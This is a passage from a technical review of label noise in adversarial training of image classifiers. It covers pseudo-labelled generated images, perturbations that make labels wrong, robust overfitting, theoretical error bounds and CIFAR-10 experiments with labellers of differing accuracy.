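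The two sets of findings can both be right because they involve very different kinds of noise. Zhu and colleagues mostly flipped labels at random, so most of a mislabelled image's neighbours had correct labels. In *FrameShield*, a model made the errors, and it probably mislabelled many successive chunks of a video together because they look alike. In the example on the line, suppose that all the points in a stretch of width w carry the wrong label, and count a point as lost if an attacker can make the classifier contradict its assigned label. A classifier that ignores the stretch loses all the points in it, a width of w. One that fits a wide stretch loses the points within ε of each border, on both sides, a total width of 4ε. Adversarial training should therefore smooth over stretches narrower than 4ε and fit wider ones. Once the classifier has fitted a stretch, it misclassifies every class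 0 input there, and an attacker can make it misclassify those up to ε beyond the stretch.

By the same calculation, a smaller ε gives weaker protection. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 16 times as large as the one in *FrameShield*, although the comparison is loose because a video chunk has far more values to perturb. The finding that PGD training could memorise random labels at 1/255 but not at 2/255 is consistent with this. Nafez and colleagues had little room to increase ε, because even with correct frame labels, training at 1/255 or 2/255 reduced detection on unaltered videos almost to chance.

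The number of classes and the loss may also have contributed. With ten classes and 40 per cent uniform noise, 60 per cent of the cats still carry the label "cat", and each wrong label accounts for only 4.4 per cent. With two classes and the same noise rate, the split is 60 to 40, and a slight imbalance in one kind of scene can make the wrong label the majority there. *FrameShield* also trains on the PGD loss, so the wrong label affects both the attack and the weight update. Nafez and colleagues motivate their method with a TRADES-like attack on the model's own predictions, but their final loss uses the assigned labels.

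Finally, the two papers measured different things. Zhu and colleagues' evidence of resistance is accuracy on unaltered images, and by a similar measure the noise in *FrameShield* looks harmless. Over whole test sets without an attack, the detectors trained on pseudo-labels alone scored 88.2, 83.1 and 80.6 per cent, compared with 85.1, 80.2 and 78.9 for those also trained on the synthetic anomalies. Under attack, the detectors trained on pseudo-labels alone scored 4 to 12 points lower than the others.

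## Labels that the attack itself makes wrong

A correct label can become wrong during adversarial training, which relies on the true class staying the same throughout the perturbation ball. If the attack makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, the network learns from a wrong label, even though every label in the training set is correct.

### The mismatch between image and label

Few images change from clearly a horse to clearly a dog, so *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* describes the problem with probabilities. Each image x has a true label distribution P(Y|x), which one can think of as the share of careful observers who would choose each class. A clear photograph might be 100 per cent "horse", and its perturbed version x' 90 per cent "horse" and 10 per cent "dog". The trainer copies the label of x to x' regardless. If the original labels are correct, the mismatch is the total variation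 distance between the two distributions:

$$\|P(Y\mid x)-P(Y'\mid x')\|_{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_j\big|P(Y=j\mid x)-P(Y'=j\mid x')\big|$$

In the example, the distance is 0.1. The paper proves that the expected noise rate of the perturbed set is at least the average distance. If every image changed as much as the horse did, at least 10 per cent of the labels would count as wrong.

This is a looser sense of "wrong" than in a human audit. If the true class is taken to be the most likely one, all those labels are still right, and their only error is that they train the network to give that class a probability of 100 per cent when it should give 90 per cent.

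The paper also derives a lower bound on the noise rate, for an attacker who takes one gradient step against a classifier that knows the true distributions. Apart from a sampling term that vanishes for large training sets, it is

$$\eta'\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

where η' is the noise rate after the attack and q is the average true probability of the assigned label before it. L limits how fast the probability of the label can change with the image, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature within the ball. For small ε, the guaranteed noise grows with the size of the perturbation and with the ambiguity of the original images.

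The bound is of little use for calculating an actual noise rate. It guarantees nothing if every original image is unambiguous (q = 1). It also depends on the curvature in the flattest direction, σ_m, which is probably close to zero because most images can change in many ways that hardly affect their class. Finding out how often real attacks change what an image shows requires looking at the images.

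### A human test of attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network classified 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629 and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. The three people also labelled the originals, and their accuracy was on average 25 per cent lower on the attacked images.

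Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39 per cent of the invalid images (about 280), the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. The researchers call these images deceptive. The remaining invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object.

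They also estimate that people would classify 90.46 per cent of all 10,000 attacked images correctly, close to the limit that their scaling laws predict for networks. The raters averaged about 1,675 correct answers, or 64 per cent, on the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. The estimate assumes that people would also get the other 7,371 images right. Nobody checked this assumption, so 90.46 per cent is better read as an upper limit for these raters. The corresponding error rate of 9.5 per cent is higher than the share of invalid images, which is 7.3 per cent of the test set, because the average rater also misread some valid images.

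The study is small, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. All three human raters belonged to the research team and knew that the images had been attacked. The validity rule depends only on ratings of the attacked version, but the raters' scores imply that they also misclassified roughly 11 to 15 per cent of the originals, so some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. On the other hand, the rule is lenient, because one confident person can outvote three other raters. GPT-4, which got only 44 per cent right, could only add to the number of valid images.

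The results also come from one dataset, one perturbation limit and one unusually robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research that found adversarial images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. Attacks on a less robust network would probably produce fewer invalid images.

### Perturbed training images

The attack used in training is weaker than AutoAttack, but it can also produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse after the ten PGD steps used in training, which people might see as a horse, a dog or something in between. After AutoAttack, the same picture looks like a dog. We can't tell from one example how often this happens. The rate probably rises during training, because the network is not robust at first and early perturbations are likely to look like meaningless noise to people.

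TRADES doesn't label the perturbed picture, but it has the same problem because it penalises any change in the network's output. If the original shows a horse and the perturbed version really looks like a dog, TRADES still trains the network to classify both as horses.

Attacks may be especially likely to make labels wrong for generated images near a class boundary. An attacker can make a label wrong only if an image of another class lies within ε of the original. A clear photograph of a horse is probably far from any picture of a dog, but a generated animal that is mostly horse and partly dog may need only a small change to cross the boundary. This is an inference, since none of the experiments described here tested it on generated images.

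Some indirect evidence supports this. In the lower bound above, more ambiguous originals lead to more noise. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a simple linear classifier under certain conditions, an attack widens the gap in difficulty between an example near the decision boundary and one farther away. They then compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images. As they raised ε from 0 to 8/255, the network's error on the hard images rose considerably, while its error on the easy ones hardly changed. But these images were photographs rather than generated images, and the classifier's decision boundary need not match the point at which a person would label an image differently.

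Wang and colleagues used a selection step for their million-image CIFAR sets that probably removes many of these images of animals that look like a mix of two classes. They did not use it for their larger sets.

An audit of unperturbed images can't detect these errors, because annotators see the images before the attack makes their labels wrong. In the CIFAR-10 test set, 727 images were invalid after the attack, more than 13 times the 54 label errors that reviewers confirmed in the originals. The two counts used different standards, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

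An auditor could measure both kinds of noise by showing annotators the same 1,000 generated images before and after the training attack. Because the perturbations depend on the network's current weights, the auditor would have to repeat the annotation of the attacked images at several stages of training, and each round would take as much work as the first.

### Robust overfitting

Late in adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs without generated data, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.57 per cent at epoch 86, the best epoch on held-out images, to 44.89 per cent at epoch 400.

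*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* attributes the fall to labels that no longer fit their perturbed images. On this account, the network first learns patterns that hold for most images and later memorises the labels that don't fit. Sanyal and colleagues similarly found that, with ordinary label noise, stopping training early kept the network from memorising wrong labels and made it less vulnerable to attack.

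The best evidence for this account is an experiment that separates the perturbed images from the rest of adversarial training. The researchers perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using a robust classifier, then trained a new network on the fixed perturbed images with standard training. With large perturbations, such as 16/255, test error rose late in training. It did not rise with the original images, or with random noise as large as 80/255. The late rise in error therefore requires perturbations aimed at the class, but not an attack that adapts to the network or a robust test. It is less clear that the labels had become wrong in the ordinary sense, because such perturbations can mislead a network without changing what a person sees.

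The researchers also trained much longer than usual, at a fixed learning rate. With a fairly large network, the error on attacked test images fell, then rose, then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In ordinary training, this "double descent" usually appears only when many labels are wrong. Wrong labels may cause it here too, but the similarity doesn't prove that.

Robust overfitting was also weaker with a smaller ε, or with training images that were easy for other classifiers. Wrong labels would explain this, but so would too small a training set. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, for example, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with ε².

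The proposed remedy is to change the label of the perturbed image. The trainer first trains one robust classifier, and then uses its predictions to label the images for a second:

$$\text{new label}=\lambda\,f(x';T)+(1-\lambda)\,y$$

Here y is the original label and f(x';T) is the first classifier's prediction for the perturbed image. A temperature T above 1 makes that prediction less confident, and λ is the prediction's weight. The method uses the T and λ that best predict the labels of perturbed validation images, which were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

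With ordinary PGD training, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from a peak of 47.35 per cent to 41.42 at the end of training, a loss of 5.93 points. With the new labels it fell from 49.05 to 48.80, a loss of 0.25. On CIFAR-100, the new labels reduced the loss from 5.04 points to 0.12. The method requires training an extra network, and T and λ correct that network's predictions only on average, so an individual image's new label may still be wrong. The validation images also keep the labels of their originals, so the correction can't detect images that the attack has turned into another class.

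### Too little data or wrong labels?

Wang and colleagues note that the cause of robust overfitting is still disputed, and that many researchers blame too little data. They trained networks for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images, and their results strongly support a role for the amount of data. The second column is calculated from the 35,000 generated images they used per epoch.

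| Generated images | Average uses of each | Change in AutoAttack accuracy, best epoch to last |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −9.08 points |
| 50,000 | 280 | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | +0.15 |
| 50 million | Less than 1 | −0.02 |

In a separate comparison with larger batches, the change over 400 epochs was −9.68 points without generated data and +0.15 with 20 million generated images.

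Wrong labels alone can't explain these results. The generated images undergo the same attack, and some have wrong labels to begin with, so there is no reason to think that adding them lowers the noise rate. Yet adding about 500,000 of them stopped the fall.

Repetition of the original photographs can't explain the fall by itself either. Wang and colleagues' longest run with 20 million generated images lasted 2,400 epochs, and the network saw each original about 480 times. That is more often than in the 400-epoch run without generated data, but the longer run's AutoAttack accuracy changed by only 0.01 points between its best epoch and its last.

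The two explanations are compatible. Labels that don't fit their perturbed images may harm the network if it memorises them, and the amount of other data may determine whether it does. This would explain why error rises late in training on just 5,000 perturbed images, and why accuracy doesn't fall when the training data includes millions of generated images.

The harmful images need not have wrong labels, though. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute the harm to images that are too hard for a given network to learn robustly. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 robust networks on CIFAR-10 and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified at their best epochs. Out of 50,000 images, there were 8,979 for the smallest architecture and 1,559 for the largest. A larger network should not learn a wrong label more easily, except by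 memorising it, so most of the 8,979 images probably had suitable labels. The remaining 1,559, about 3 per cent of the training set, could include many whose labels the attack had made wrong.

When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20 per cent of the learnable images with unlearnable ones, robust overfitting became worse, although the training set stayed the same size. They also trained networks to imitate the predictions of robust teacher networks. Robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, and by 0.53 points when it was uncertain.

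Less confident labels therefore seem to help even when the original labels are right, so the success of the remedy in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* is only weak evidence that the attack had made labels wrong. A more direct test would have people inspect the perturbed training images and remove those whose labels no longer fit, then train again. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images during training. The test should compare peak robust accuracy as well as its fall late in training, because mismatched labels could lower robust accuracy throughout training even when there is enough data to prevent robust overfitting.

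## When training on noisy labels can still give a robust classifier

Training on partly wrong labels can still give a robust classifier if the classifier with the lowest error on the noisy labels also has a low error on the true ones. This depends more on where the wrong labels fall than on the noise rate. At a noise rate of 5 per cent, random wrong labels may barely raise the robust error, while concentrated ones can raise it by ten percentage points.

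### Conditions for losing nothing

Gowal and colleagues worked out when training on generated images with pseudo-labels is as good as training on the true distribution. They call an image realistic if the true distribution can produce it, and they assume that realistic images within ε of each other always belong to the same class. Two of their conditions came up with pseudo-labels: an accurate labeller, which is right on every realistic image, and no accidental adversarial examples among the generated images. The other two concern what the generator produces:

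- Matching distribution: the generator produces every set of realistic images with the same probability as the true distribution.
- Coverage: every region of realistic images, however small, has some chance of appearing in the generated set.

For a network of limited capacity, an accurate labeller and a matching distribution are enough to give a robust classifier, because they make the two training objectives identical. A network of unlimited capacity doesn't need a matching distribution, but it does need an accurate labeller, a generated set that covers all the realistic images, and no accidental adversarial examples. No ball around a realistic image then contains conflicting labels, so the network can bring its adversarial loss to zero. When it does, it must classify every point in those balls correctly, because the generated set includes every realistic image with its correct label.

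The unlimited case explains how blurry samples from a fitted Gaussian can help. Unrealistic images do no harm if the network has enough capacity to fit them along with everything else. In a smaller network, they use up capacity needed for realistic images.

Both results require an accurate labeller, which means a noise rate of zero on realistic images. They give no bound for any noise rate above zero. Unlimited capacity becomes a disadvantage once the labeller makes mistakes, because a network that reaches zero loss on the pseudo-labels also reproduces the mistakes. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and Gowal and colleagues still saw an improvement with a labeller that was only 74.5 per cent accurate.

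### Bounds for a given noise rate

We can bound the damage from imperfect labels by counting cases. The bounds below are short derivations, not published theorems. Let R(f) be the probability that classifier f is wrong somewhere in the ball around a new image, and let R̃(f) be the same probability measured against the assigned labels. Suppose training finds the classifier f̂ with the lowest R̃ in some family, such as all possible weights of one network. Let f* be the classifier in that family with the lowest R, and let R* be that lowest value.

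For a correctly labelled image, the two kinds of error are the same. They can differ only on mislabelled images, which are a share η of the total, so R and R̃ never differ by more than η. It follows that

$$R(\hat f)\;\le\;\tilde R(\hat f)+\eta\;\le\;\tilde R(f^*)+\eta\;\le\;R^*+2\eta$$

The middle step holds because f̂ has the lowest noisy error in the family. The bound makes no assumption about where the errors fall, and the loss can be that large. Suppose cats seen from behind make up 10 per cent of all images, and slightly more than half of them are labelled "dog". The noise rate is then just over 5 per cent. If nothing distinguishes the mislabelled cats from the others, the classifier gets a lower noisy error by classifying the whole group as dogs, and it is wrong on 10 per cent of images. In the one-dimensional example, a mislabelled stretch just over 4ε wide can also produce the full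 loss of 2η.

Uniform noise is much less harmful. With K classes, an image keeps its true label with probability 1 − η and gets each wrong label with probability η/(K − 1). There are three possibilities for the classifier's predictions within a ball:

| Predictions in the ball | Error against the true label | Average error against the assigned label |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | η |
| All the same wrong class | 1 | 1 − η/(K − 1) |
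| More than one class | 1 | 1 |

Let N be the probability that the ball contains more than one predicted class. Averaging over the three cases gives

$$\tilde R=\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)R+\eta+\frac{\eta}{K-1}\,N$$

Without an attack, N is zero, and the classifier with the lowest noisy error is exactly the one with the lowest true error. An attack makes a small difference. Noisy labels penalise a consistent wrong prediction slightly less than a changing one, because the consistent prediction will sometimes match a wrong label. The classifier f̂ may therefore get a few more images wrong in exchange for more consistent predictions. This can't go far, because N is never larger than R: a prediction that changes within the ball is wrong somewhere in it. Comparing f̂ with f* gives

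$$R(\hat f)\;\le\;\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta K/(K-1)}\;R^*$$

With ten classes, the factor is 1.006 at a noise rate of 5 per cent and 1.029 at 20 per cent.

The same argument works for structured noise that depends only on the true class. In terms of the transition matrix T, every error on an image of class i raises the expected noisy error by at least T_ii − T_ij for some wrong class j, and by at most T_ii. Therefore

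$$R(\hat f)\;\le\;\frac{\max_i T_{ii}}{\min_{i\ne j}\,(T_{ii}-T_{ij})}\;R^*$$

as long as the denominator is positive, which means that the images of every class carry the correct label more often than any single wrong one. For the cats, dogs and trucks that illustrated label noise earlier, the factor is 1.14 under uniform noise and 2.5 when 30 per cent of cats and dogs swap labels, although the noise rate is 20 per cent in both cases.

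Suppose there are ten classes and the best classifier in the family has a robust error of 30 per cent. The table gives the highest robust error, in per cent, that each bound then allows.

| Label errors | η = 5% | η = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the nine wrong classes | 30.2 | 30.9 |
| Each class mistaken for only one other | 31.7 | 40.0 |
| Arbitrary | 40 | 70 |

These figures assume unlimited data, a trainer that minimises the share of errors, and a generator that matches the true distribution. The uniform bound also requires η to be below (K − 1)/K (90 per cent for ten classes), the rate at which the labels carry no information.

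Real training departs from these assumptions. With limited data, a network can lower its training error by memorising wrong labels. This doesn't lower R̃, which is measured on new images with label errors the network has not seen, so the bounds don't apply to such a network. Real training also minimises cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. One label that contradicts a very confident prediction can add more loss than many mild errors, so η no longer limits the difference between the true and noisy losses.

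Pseudo-labels usually violate the assumption that errors depend only on the class, because a labelling classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar images. If it labels most rear views of cats as "dog", only the 2η bound still applies to that group, even when the correct label is by far the most common one for cats as a whole.

### The part of robustness that needs no labels

A classifier's robust error is at most its error on unaltered images plus the rate at which attacks change its predictions, and that rate can be measured without labels. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) used this split in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* to argue that unlabelled images can supply most of the extra data robust training needs. They point out that the second term is the larger one on test images. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, got about 13 per cent of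 unaltered test images wrong, and its error rose by another 41 points under attack.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves a general bound on robust error that has two terms. A trainer can reduce the first with unlabelled data alone, and the second comes from the standard theory of learning with labels. With enough unlabelled data, learning a robust classifier becomes almost as easy as learning an ordinary one. The result assumes that the unlabelled images come from the true distribution and that the labels are correct, so it applies to missing labels rather than wrong ones.

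The split also helps to predict what wrong labels do in TRADES, where only the clean term uses them. Replace the TRADES losses with error rates, so that the trainer minimises E + βN, where E is the clean error. By the same count as before, uniform noise turns this into

$$\eta+\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)E+\beta N$$

The constant η doesn't affect which classifier is best. The noise only reduces the weight of the clean term, which has the same effect as raising β. With ten classes, 20 per cent noise and β = 6, training produces the classifier that β = 7.7 would give on correct labels. Uniform noise should therefore make the classifier slightly more stable and slightly less accurate, and a lower β would undo this. Cross-entropy and KL divergence don't behave exactly like error rates, so the calculated size of the shift is only a rough estimate.

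### The extra data that noise requires

Uniform noise makes good and bad classifiers look more alike. Suppose that one classifier's robust error is two points lower than another's. With ten classes and 20 per cent noise, the gap on noisy labels is only about 1.6 points, ignoring the small term in N. The random error in measuring such a gap stays about the same, and it falls with the square root of the number of images. Detecting the gap equally reliably therefore takes more images, by a factor of roughly

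$$\frac{1}{\big(1-\eta K/(K-1)\big)^2}$$

For two classes, the factor is 1/(1 − 2η)². At 5 per cent noise, it is 1.12 with ten classes and 1.23 with two. At 20 per cent noise, it is 1.65 with ten classes and 2.8 with two. At 40 per cent noise with two classes, it is 25.

By this measure, 50 million generated images with 5 per cent uniform noise are as useful as about 45 million with perfect labels. That loss matters little when images are easy to generate. But the calculation compares two fixed classifiers, whereas training a large network selects from so many that some fit the wrong labels by chance, so the loss may be larger in practice. Generating more images doesn't help against systematic errors.

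Adding original photographs to the training data lowers the share of wrong labels. Gowal and colleagues treat the mixture as a single dataset in which every photograph is labelled correctly. If photographs make up a share α of each batch, the bound for arbitrary errors falls from 2η to 2(1 − α)η. With 20 per cent photographs and η at 5 per cent, the possible loss is 8 points instead of 10. But a larger share of photographs leaves less room for new images, which were the reason for using a generator.

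A generator that misses the true distribution adds another term. Let τ be the total variation distance between generated and real images, each taken with its true class. The same chain of inequalities as before gives

$$R(\hat f)\;\le\;R^*+2(1-\alpha)(\eta+\tau)$$

This bound is correct but useless for EDM's CIFAR-10 images. In You and colleagues' results, τ is at least 0.97, so the right-hand side is above 1 even when photographs make up 20 per cent of the data. Total variation counts even a faint texture as a complete mismatch, so a useful bound needs a distance measure that is less sensitive to small differences or a more specific model of the data.

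### Self-training on Gaussian clouds

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* takes the more specific route, with Schmidt and colleagues' two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, here labelled +1 and −1 and centred at μ and −μ. Training goes as follows:

1. Multiply each labelled point by its label and average the results. The average is an estimate of μ, and the labeller assigns a point to the class on whose side of the origin it lies, measured along this estimate.
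2. Use the labeller to give pseudo-labels to a much larger set of unlabelled points.
3. Multiply each of these points by its pseudo-label and average again. This second average defines the final classifier.

A point of true class y has the form yμ + z, where z is random noise. A correct pseudo-label contributes +μ to the second average, and a wrong one contributes −μ, so the final average is

$$\hat\theta=\gamma\mu+\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i z_i,\qquad \gamma=1-2\times(\text{share of wrong pseudo-labels})$$

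where ñ is the number of unlabelled points. Wrong labels shorten the useful part of the average without turning it in another direction, and only the direction matters to the classifier. As ñ grows, the random part shrinks and the direction approaches that of μ.

The theorem starts from n₀ labelled points, enough for a labeller that is wrong on up to a third of new points. It then guarantees an expected robust error of at most 0.1 per cent if

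$$\tilde n\;\ge\;288\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

and d is large enough compared with n₀. If all the points had correct labels, a 4 would replace the 288. For example, with n₀ = 100, d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.5 (half the typical size of a coordinate of μ), the formulas give 720,000 unlabelled points or 10,000 labelled ones.

Most of this 72-fold difference comes from wrong labels. The number of points needed grows as 1/γ², which is the same 1/(1 − 2η)² as in the comparison of two classifiers. When a third of the labels are wrong, γ is about 1/3 and the factor is about 9. The proof allows for γ as low as 1/6, which raises the factor to 36, and a rough bound on the random part doubles that. Wrong labels therefore probably increase the number of points needed by much less than the theorem suggests.

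The errors in this model are systematic, since every point of the +1 cloud that falls on the wrong side of the labeller's boundary gets the wrong label. They still do little harm, because they depend on the noise z only along the labeller's direction. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise averages out as if it were independent of the labels.

This result depends on averaging. The labeller fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, so a method that only fit those labels on unaltered points could return the labeller itself. The averaging rule also can't memorise individual labels. Using a linear classifier isn't enough to guarantee the result, because Hao and Zhang's linear models fit every noisy label exactly and were vulnerable to attack. The result also isn't guaranteed for a deep network that can memorise labels.

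Uesato and colleagues proved a similar theorem for clouds that are much further apart relative to their spread. With high probability, one labelled point and at least cε²√d unlabelled points, where c is a constant, give a robust error of at most 1 per cent. The proof works with c = 256 when ε is not too small, so about 890 unlabelled points are enough when d = 3,072 and ε = 0.25.

The two theorems make different assumptions about wrong labels. Uesato and colleagues' proof requires a labeller that is more than 99 per cent accurate, but it holds however that labeller works and whichever points it gets wrong. A single labelled point is almost always enough to build such a labeller, because the clouds are so far apart. The theorem in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* allows far more errors, but only if they come from one particular linear labeller.

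Junk images are less harmful than wrong labels in this model. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* also analyses a set in which only a share α of the points belong to the two clouds. The rest come from a cloud around the origin and carry no information about μ. Self-training still works, but it needs 1/α² times as many points in total, and the paper shows that this rate can't be improved except for the constant. A junk point contributes nothing to the average, whereas a mislabelled point also cancels a correct one. By this reckoning, a generated image with no recognisable class does about half as much damage to the average as a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat". If 10 per cent of the set is junk, the trainer needs about 1.23 times as many points, compared with 1.56 times if 10 per cent of the labels are wrong at random.

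Generated clouds may also lie in slightly the wrong place. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, moved the cloud centres to cμ and −cμ and used a labeller trained on real points. Their theorem replaces the 288 with 288/c, so fewer generated points are needed when the generated classes lie further apart than the real ones, because the labeller makes fewer mistakes and each point carries more signal. The averaging argument suggests a factor of 1/c², so 288/c is higher than necessary when c is above 1 and probably too low when c is well below 1. In simulations, separation mattered a lot with 10 generated points and much less with 100.

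They also found that generated data are best for robustness when their centres lie in the direction of μ − ε**1**, where **1** is a vector of ones, rather than μ. An attacker can move every coordinate by ε, which cancels that much of the difference between the classes, so the best direction gives little weight to coordinates that barely differ. Robust error is highest when the centres are at right angles to this direction. A generator can therefore harm robustness by separating the classes along the wrong features, even if every label is correct.

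### The distance between generated and real images

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a bound that doesn't depend on Gaussian clouds. They measure robustness by Rob(h), the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier h gets wrong. If the real distribution D and the generated distribution D̃ contain the classes in the same proportions, then for every classifier

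$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\;\le\;\mathbb E_y\big[W(D|y,\;\tilde D|y)\big]$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that images must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound holds because if a real cat and a generated cat are two units apart, their distances to the nearest misclassified point can differ by at most two units. Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance is small when the distributions differ only by a faint texture.

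The theorem has no separate term for label errors, but they affect the right-hand side. If some images labelled "cat" are dogs, the calculation has to match those dogs with real cats. Suppose that each dog is 10 units further from its match, in Euclidean distance, than a correctly labelled image would be. Each percentage point of noise then raises the bound by up to 0.1, so 5 per cent noise could raise it by about the usual Euclidean limit of 128/255. This is a worst case over all classifiers, and the actual effect would differ between a classifier that treats the mislabelled dogs as dogs and one that has memorised their labels.

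The bound covers only the step from generated to real data. A classifier must also be robust on its training images, and that robustness must carry over to new generated images. Average distance also differs from robust accuracy, because a few images with very large distances can raise the average while many others lie within ε of an error.

The Wasserstein distance is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues use a substitute called ARC to estimate how close the real and generated distributions are. They train networks to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both, and record how quickly accuracy falls towards 50 per cent as the perturbation limit grows. A fast fall means the two distributions are close. They prove that the Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC. However, the networks aren't given the labels, so ARC, like FID, can't detect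 label errors.

### Label cost and generator cost

These bounds do not explain why pseudo-labelled data should help adversarial training more than ordinary training. *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) offers an explanation that covers linear and logistic regression. It splits the excess robust risk into three parts, which come from errors in the labeller, differences between generated and real images, and the interaction between these two.

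Linear regression with Gaussian inputs shows the difference most clearly. Let θ₀ be the true weights and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. The best weights under attack are

$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

where λ is zero without an attack and positive with one. In ordinary training, the best weights are just θ₀. The labeller has already estimated these from the labelled data, and training on any number of its pseudo-labels returns the same estimate. The robust weights also depend on Σ, and unlabelled inputs help to estimate that.

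Errors in the labeller also matter less under attack. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the robust weights are θ₀/(1 + λ), so an error in the estimate of θ₀ is also divided by 1 + λ, apart from its effect on λ. As the attack grew stronger in Xing and colleagues' calculations, the risk added by wrong labels became much smaller than the total risk of training on the labelled data alone. But it doesn't disappear. They prove that no method can bring the excess risk below a constant multiple of the unavoidable error in estimating θ₀, and unlabelled inputs contain no information about the labels.

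The error from the generator has a bias and a variance. More generated data reduce the variance, but the bias from a poor generator matters more as generated data make up more of the training set. A small amount of data from a poor generator can therefore help even when a large amount would do harm. Giving generated images a lower weight reduces the problem, and with the best weight, a larger generated set is always better in their model. They also show that a generator trained only on the labelled set can help if the inputs have a simple covariance structure that the generator exploits and ordinary adversarial training doesn't, because the generated samples pass that structure on.

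This theory assumes a mild form of label error. For classification, the trainer draws each pseudo-label at random according to the labeller's predicted probabilities, so the labels are about as variable as real ones. The only error is in those probabilities, and it shrinks as the labelled set grows. The theory does not include a fixed noise rate or a generator that produces a dog when asked for a cat. More labelled data for the labeller would not remove such errors.

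Xing's *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) extends the analysis to two-layer neural networks, which are closer to practice than a linear model. It again uses a labeller, followed by adversarial training on real and generated data. But regression labels are numbers, which can be slightly off in a way that class labels can't, so the effect of a given share of wrong class labels remains a separate problem.

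## Experiments on clean and robust accuracy

Generated images raise robust accuracy even when many of their labels are wrong, though less than they would with better labels. The most direct evidence is an experiment that changed the classifier supplying the labels. Most other experiments changed the images along with the labels, so it is harder to tell how much of each result is due to the labels.

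### Labellers of different accuracy

Gowal and colleagues generated one million CIFAR-10 images with the diffusion model DDPM and labelled them repeatedly, each time with a classifier of different accuracy. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of the networks they trained. WRN-28-10 is a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and 36 million weights, and WRN-70-16 has 70 layers and 267 million.

| Network | No generated data | Labels from a 74.47% accurate classifier | Labels from a 95.68% accurate classifier |
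|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 58.15 | 60.73 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 59.83 | 63.58 |

The weaker labeller misclassified a quarter of the real test images. Its labels still improved the smaller network by 3.7 points, compared with 6.3 for the better labeller, and the larger network by 2.7 points, compared with 6.4.

The columns are not perfectly comparable. All the runs with generated data used TRADES, and the attack at test time was the same or nearly so. But the last column comes from the main runs, for which Gowal and colleagues tried many proportions of original and generated images, and they don't give the proportion for the runs with the weaker labeller. The proportion has a large effect. WRN-28-10 reached 60.73 per cent with the best mix and 58.43 per cent with generated images alone. That 2.3-point difference is almost as large as the 2.6 points between the two labellers.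 The direction of the effect of labeller accuracy is more certain than its size, since Gowal and colleagues report that robustness rose with the labeller's accuracy within the labeller experiment itself.

The baseline of 57.14 per cent comes from an earlier paper, whose network trained for 200 epochs instead of 400. The shorter training probably makes little difference. When Wang and colleagues trained a network without generated data for 800 epochs rather than 400, its best robust accuracy fell from 54.57 to 53.13 per cent.

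The weaker labeller's error rate is 25.5 per cent on photographs but could be higher or lower on DDPM's images, so its results can't be treated as results for a noise rate of 25.5 per cent. The original photographs in each batch also reduce the overall share of wrong labels. If they made up 30 per cent of the batch, for example, a noise rate of 25.5 per cent among the generated images would become about 18 per cent overall. Changing the labeller probably also changes the images slightly, because the usual procedure keeps sampling until each predicted class has 100,000 images.

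If we take 25.5 per cent as a rough upper figure for the noise rate, the theoretical bounds limit the rise in robust error to about 1.5 points for uniform errors over ten classes and about 51 points for arbitrary errors. The measured losses of 2.6 and 3.8 points are far closer to the first limit, but they exceed it. Some of the excess may come from errors concentrated on similar images, as one would expect from a classifier, and some from the limited amount of data.

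The bad labels reduced the larger network's accuracy more than the smaller one's, as one would expect if extra capacity lets a network fit more of the errors. However, robust accuracy varied by about 0.39 points between ten identical runs without generated data, so the 1.2-point difference between the two drops could easily be partly due to chance.

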